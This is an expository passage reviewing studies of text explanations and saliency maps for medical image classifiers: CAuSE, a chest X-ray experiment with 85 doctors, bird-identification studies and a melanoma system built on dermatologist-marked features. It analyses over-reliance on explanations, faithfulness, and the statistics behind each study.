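Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, add a stronger requirement for classifiers that use both images and text. They train a language model on human explanations, including those Park and colleagues collected, and feed the model's output into a copy of the classifier's final layers. The copy must give the same answer as the frozen original, and must also respond in the same way when the researchers replace some of the network's internal values for one input with those from another.

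This could detect an explainer that gives the right answers but responds differently when its internal values change. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that CAuSE did better than other methods on their measure of faithfulness. However, the copy receives the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the sentence, rather than the finished sentence itself. These scores can contain information that the chosen words do not. As with WeNLEX, the numbers behind an explanation could match the classifier closely while the sentence a person reads gives a different reason.

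## Do clinicians judge better with text, a map or both?

A text explanation whose link to the classifier is uncertain may still help a doctor decide whether to accept a diagnosis. The five doctors who preferred generated sentences to maps in the hip-fracture study never had to reject a wrong diagnosis, so their ratings don't show whether text helps with that decision. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* by asking 85 doctors and medical students to judge a classifier's diagnoses of chest X-rays, three in ten of which were wrong. The diagnoses came with text, a saliency map, both or neither.

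Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But participants accepted more wrong diagnoses with text alone than with a map. Combining text and a map helped when good explanations came with right diagnoses and poor explanations with wrong ones.

### Four conditions, one classifier

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each condition. For each X-ray, they saw some patient information and one diagnosis from the classifier, such as pneumonia or atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). They rated the diagnosis "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". Someone who accepted every diagnosis would have been right 70% of the time.

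The same classifier made all the diagnoses, but Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI model so that a bad experience with one would not affect their trust in the next. Each X-ray appeared equally often in each condition, and the order of the conditions was random. Participants had to take three-minute breaks between conditions, and the best-performing fifth earned double pay.

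The participants ranged from medical students to trainee radiologists, mostly from the UK and Romania. Kayser and colleagues left out specialist radiologists because such systems are most useful to people who can read X-rays but are not experts.

### Text from hospital reports, maps from the classifier

The text generator was trained on MIMIC-NLE, a dataset of natural language explanations (NLEs) taken from radiologists' reports. Radiologists wrote these reports during ordinary hospital work, not to explain a classifier, but they often linked a diagnosis to the evidence for it, for example by saying that cloudy areas at the base of both lungs may represent pneumonia. MIMIC-NLE collects such passages, including details about the location and severity of the evidence, the radiologist's certainty, and other possible explanations. Unlike the hip-fracture template, a generator trained on this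 text can produce explanations that express doubt.

The classifier is a DenseNet, like the one in the hip-fracture system. It represents each X-ray as a 7 by 7 grid, with 1,024 numbers in each cell. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, writes an explanation from this grid and the classifier's diagnosis. Because the transformer receives the diagnosis, it is less likely than the hip-fracture generator to contradict it, but it will also write a justification for a wrong diagnosis.

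Kayser and colleagues made the maps by applying Grad-CAM to the same DenseNet. The map and the text start from the same internal features but, as in the hip-fracture system, nothing ensures that they agree. The researchers did not measure how faithful either is to the model.

### Good explanations of wrong diagnoses

Three experienced radiologists judged the diagnoses and the explanations separately. A diagnosis counted as right if most of them thought the condition was at least "maybe present". They also rated the map, the text and the two together from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information each contained.

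For a wrong diagnosis, they rated how well the explanation identified findings that would be relevant to it. Suppose the classifier wrongly suggests pneumonia and the text mentions a cloudy area in the left lung. If the cloudy area is there but has another cause, the text can get a high rating. If the lung is clear, it should get a low one. Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the median, which gives four combinations:

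| | Explanation rated in the lower half | Explanation rated in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Revealing: may expose the mistake | Misleading: may make the mistake believable |
| Right diagnosis | Confusing: may cast doubt on a right answer | Convincing: may support a right answer |

They call revealing and convincing explanations "insightful" and misleading and confusing ones "deceptive". These names describe how an explanation affects the reader, not how faithfully it reflects the classifier.

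Which diagnoses were right is also less certain than the table suggests. Kayser and colleagues removed X-rays that one radiologist had marked "not present" and another "definitely present". On the remaining 80, pairs of radiologists still agreed only moderately about whether the condition was present, with kappa scores of 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

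### How gains and losses cancel

When the classifier's diagnosis was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both text and maps, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only maps. The text-only group over-relied on the classifier, agreeing with its wrong diagnoses more often than the other groups did.

A worked example shows how this can leave overall accuracy unchanged. In each condition, a participant saw 20 cases, 6 with a wrong diagnosis and 14 with a right one. A loss of 7.3 points on the 6 wrong diagnoses costs

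$$6\times 0.073\approx 0.44$$

correct answers. To make up for this on the 14 right diagnoses, text would need to raise accuracy there by

$$\frac{0.44}{14}\approx 0.031,$$

or about 3.1 points. This figure is a calculation, not a result from the experiment, but the overall rates of agreement fit it well. Participants accepted 67.3% of diagnoses with text alone and an average of 63.8% with the other formats. That difference is 0.7 of a case in every 20. If overall accuracy stays the same, half of the extra acceptances must be of right diagnoses and half of wrong ones. Text made participants more willing to agree but no better at telling which diagnoses deserved it.

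Whether this willingness does harm depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The next table applies the same two figures, a gain of 3.1 points on right diagnoses and a loss of 7.3 on wrong ones, to 20 cases from classifiers of different quality:

| Classifier's accuracy | Correct answers gained | Correct answers lost | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.73 | −2.1 points |
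| 70% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.15 | +2.1 points |

People may behave differently with a better or worse classifier. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, although rejecting a correct diagnosis of pneumonia may do more harm than accepting a wrong one.

Kayser and colleagues could have missed a small difference in overall accuracy. A rough calculation that treats their 1,700 answers per condition as independent suggests that differences below about 3 points would not be significant. For wrong diagnoses, they had only 510 answers per condition, so the threshold rises to about 6 points, which the differences of 7.3 and 6.2 points only just exceed.

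The quality of the text also mattered. When the diagnosis was wrong but the text was rated highly, participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the diagnosis than with no explanation. A true description of something visible on the X-ray may make a wrong diagnosis believable. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was poor, the same willingness to agree helped participants, and text alone outperformed maps by 6.6 points and the combination by 5.7.

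### When the combination helped

The combination did best with insightful explanations, whose quality matched that of the diagnosis. In these cases, participants who saw both formats were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone, and 4.5 points more accurate than those with maps alone. Since Kayser and colleagues give an accuracy of 76.5% for text alone, the other percentages follow by arithmetic:

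| Format | Accuracy with insightful explanations |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 77.3% |
| Map | 79.1% |
| Text | 76.5% |
| Both | 83.6% |

Text alone was no better than no explanation, even in the cases where explanations should help most. When the explanations were deceptive, maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Text and maps together lowered it by 3.9 points, although that drop was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

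A doctor can't know in advance whether an explanation will be insightful, so a hospital would not gain 6.3 points by adding both formats. We can use the median split to estimate how many cases were insightful. Of the 80 X-rays, 56 had a right diagnosis and 24 a wrong one, and about 40 explanations in each format were in the upper half. If all 40 had accompanied right diagnoses, 64 cases would have been insightful. The number would have been 40 if quality had been unrelated to the diagnosis. The true number was probably in between, because right diagnoses tended to have better explanations.

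If the changes of 6.3 and 3.9 points are both relative to no explanation, the combination would improve overall accuracy by very roughly 1 to 4 points. Much of that range would be too small for this experiment to detect. Kayser and colleagues also mention a smaller gain of 4.3 points for the combination but don't make clear what they compared it with.

Another weakness of the comparison between formats is that each format had its own ratings, so an X-ray could count as insightful for the combination but not for text. For the condition without explanations, the researchers used the average of the other ratings. Some of the combination's advantage could come from a different selection of X-rays, though the statistical analysis accounted for differences in difficulty.

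Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the information from the two formats. If the text describes the base of the left lung and the map marks the right shoulder, the mismatch is a reason for doubt. But a map could also reduce over-reliance simply by making people trust the system less. Pairing the text with a map from a different X-ray could help separate these explanations. If that map reduced over-reliance as much as the real one, the reduction would come from lower trust rather than from the map's information.

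### Which results survive the correction

The accuracies above are predictions from a statistical model, not raw averages. In simplified notation, it is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1A_j+\beta_2T+\beta_3TA_j+\beta_4TE+\beta_5TEA_j+u_i+v_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that participant $i$ judges X-ray $j$ correctly. $A_j$ is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong, $T$ is the format, and $E$ is the explanation's rating. With the products of these terms, a high rating can help when the diagnosis is right and hurt when it is wrong, by different amounts for text and maps. The last two terms account for the participant's skill and the X-ray's difficulty. The X-rays varied much more in difficulty (variance 0.295) than the participants did in skill (0.059).

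Together, all the terms involving format or rating significantly improved the model's fit (p = 0.005), which is good evidence that the explanations made some difference. It is harder to tell which individual differences are real, because Kayser and colleagues compared four formats in several groups of cases. The first credit survey had the same problem of multiple tests.

They corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ where

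$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

Every result up to that position counts as significant. With ten tests, a p-value of 0.004 would pass whatever the others were, but one of 0.04 would pass only if at least seven others passed with it.

After the correction, some effects were no longer significant, but combining text with a saliency map still gave a significant benefit when explanations were insightful. Kayser and colleagues name no other surviving effect when they describe the correction. Before it, the combination's advantages over no explanation and over text alone had p-values below 0.005, while the p-values for over-reliance on text were reported only as below 0.05. The abstract presents over-reliance on text as a main finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the combination's benefit.

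### Preferences pointed towards text

After the test, participants ranked the four supposed models:

| Format | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Both | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Text had the best average rank and the best ratings on five qualities, including trust and clarity about how the AI reached its diagnosis. On average, participants thought the model was 17% less accurate with maps than with text, although the classifier was the same. Similarly, people who read the credit explanations were more confident in their understanding than their answers justified.

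Participants also rated how useful each explanation was for judging the case, and again rated text highest. But those who correctly rejected a wrong diagnosis rated maps as more useful when the radiologists had given those maps lower ratings. A map that marks an irrelevant area can make it obvious that something is wrong. Text did not have this advantage, perhaps because false text can still read fluently.

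Explanations also took time. Participants needed 36.0 seconds per case without one, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Adding the map to the text took only 0.3 seconds more.

People sometimes prefer pictures to words. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app tended to prefer explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird in their photograph to explanations that only listed the parts. Users given only a list have to find each part themselves, whereas the sentences about X-rays could include a location.

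### Wrong explanations of birds

Kayser and colleagues suspected that people over-relied on text because of its assertive or human-like style. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues had already tested the effect of assertive wording on 136 people in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They used a bird-identification quiz to divide the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. The figures below come from the preprint.

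Participants first identified each of 12 birds on their own, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own answer. Some read sentences from a version of the 2016 bird generator, and others saw the three most similar training photographs, based on the AI's features. These photographs show which images the AI processes as similar, but they do not mark any part of the bird, so the study did not compare text with saliency maps.

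The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about the other six, and half the explanations in each group were incorrect. An explanation counted as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the species the AI named. For example, the AI correctly identified a cerulean warbler, but its explanation described "a grey head", which the species does not have.

Whether an explanation began with "This is definitely", "This might be" or neither made no significant difference to how much people relied on the AI. This is some evidence against assertiveness causing over-reliance, but Morrison and colleagues changed only a few words around the same short description, and a radiologist's report can express certainty and doubt in many more ways.

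Non-experts relied heavily on the AI. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 89% of the time with a correct text and 86% with an incorrect one. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer only 5% of the time with a correct text and never with an incorrect one. Only 28 non-experts saw text, so these last figures come from few answers.

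Incorrect text seems to have hurt non-experts' accuracy, which was 49.3% with correct explanations and 36.7% with incorrect ones. The size of this drop is hard to explain, though, because non-experts followed correct advice almost as often in both cases.

The photographs had a clearer effect on experts. When the AI was wrong, experts kept a correct first answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect, often showing a mixture of species, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the species the AI had named. A consistent explanation made the wrong answer more persuasive, much as the highly rated explanations of wrong diagnoses did for the X-rays. With text, the difference was much smaller and not significant.

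Morrison and colleagues' results resemble Kayser and colleagues' finding that the correctness of an explanation mattered less for text than for visual formats, though Morrison and colleagues did not set out to compare the two. Anyone can see that three photographs show different birds, but a reader has to know what a cerulean warbler looks like to notice that "a grey head" is wrong. The text explanations were also so general that many would have fitted several species.

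Incorrect text explanations may impair people's judgment even after they stop using the AI. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people classified architectural styles with the help of text explanations. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone.

### Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' own terms

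In both experiments, the text generators learned to imitate what people write. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, linked the text more closely to the diagnosis. They wanted to close what they call the interpretability gap. As in the beak example, a map marks part of a mole but doesn't show which feature there affected the diagnosis.

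Their system names the feature. To train it, 14 dermatologists marked features in 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles. They already knew each diagnosis and chose the features that supported it from a fixed list, which included "grey patterns" and black dots near the edge. The network learned to predict these features instead of the diagnosis. The system then diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma features, and a harmless mole otherwise.

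During training, the network also had to produce Grad-CAM maps that overlapped with the regions the dermatologists had marked. For regions with sharp edges, the penalty for a poor match is

$$1-\frac{2\,|A\cap H|}{|A|+|H|}$$

where $|A|$ is the area marked by the map, $|H|$ is the area marked by the dermatologists, and $|A\cap H|$ is the overlap. If the map covers 40 pixels, the dermatologists' region covers 60, and 30 pixels are in both, the penalty is 1 − 60/100 = 0.4. This makes the network more likely to look for a feature where a dermatologist would.

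The user sees the names of the detected features, with a note on whether the evidence for them is strong, and white outlines around the corresponding regions. Because the diagnosis depends on these features, the text reports something the system used, unlike a sentence that a separate generator learned to write. The network might still detect "grey patterns" from something other than grey patterns, so the text is faithful to the final rule but not necessarily to the steps before it. The system reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for melanomas and for moles.)

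Chanda and colleagues tested the system with 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists. Most judged the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the explanation.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
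| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis clearly helped clinicians, but adding the explanation did not significantly increase their accuracy (p = 0.34). The explanation did increase their overall agreement with the AI (p = 0.009). Agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose by about 5 points, but this could be chance (p = 0.126). Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose significantly, by 12%, as did their trust in the AI's, by 18%.

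These results fit the pattern from the X-ray experiment, where explanations increased agreement more than accuracy. They don't establish whether the text or the maps caused the effect, because Chanda and colleagues always showed the two together, a limitation they acknowledge. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so some of the extra confidence could come from seeing the same images for a third time.

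Experience with dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, made a small difference. Clinicians with more experience tended to gain slightly more from the explanations, and the group that rarely used dermoscopy lost the most accuracy when the explanations appeared. Terms like "pseudopods" probably don't help much if a clinician can't recognise those features in the image.

For melanomas, clinicians also trusted the AI more when its features matched those they had chosen in the first round (correlation 0.23). This is sensible if the clinician is right, but it favours plausible explanations over surprising ones.

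A 2025 follow-up with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a more positive result. Seventy-six dermatologists judged 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was significantly higher, by 2.8 points, with explanations than with the diagnosis alone. They also looked at more points in the image when they disagreed with the AI. Explanations of this kind may have a small benefit that the first experiment could not separate from chance.

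Text is less common than images in this field. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers with explanations for skin-cancer systems, of which 17 used images and eight used text based on concepts that dermatologists know.

### What readers think a region means

The three clinician experiments and the bird experiment all measured whether people reached the right answer. None tested whether text changed what people thought a highlighted region meant. Kayser and colleagues asked participants whether it was clear how the AI had reached a diagnosis, but a participant could answer yes and still be mistaken about the reason.

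The melanoma system would suit such a test because it records which feature belongs to each outlined region. One group of dermatologists could see only the outlines, and another could see the outlines with text. Both groups could say which feature they thought the system had found. They should then also predict the system's diagnosis for a version of the image with that feature removed, because the group with text could copy the answer to the first question.

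People's prior knowledge would complicate the results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* argues that image tasks are less suitable for measuring understanding, citing earlier work on how people's intuitions affect what they learn from explanations. A dermatologist might name the right feature without text because any dermatologist would look for it.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) contains an example where such knowledge would not be enough. In its bird experiment, an AI looks for named features to distinguish Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. A yellow or orange chest is evidence for Le Conte's sparrow, and a striped chest is evidence for the Savannah sparrow. If a map marked only the chest, even an expert would have to guess which of these two features the AI had found, and the wrong guess would point to the other species.
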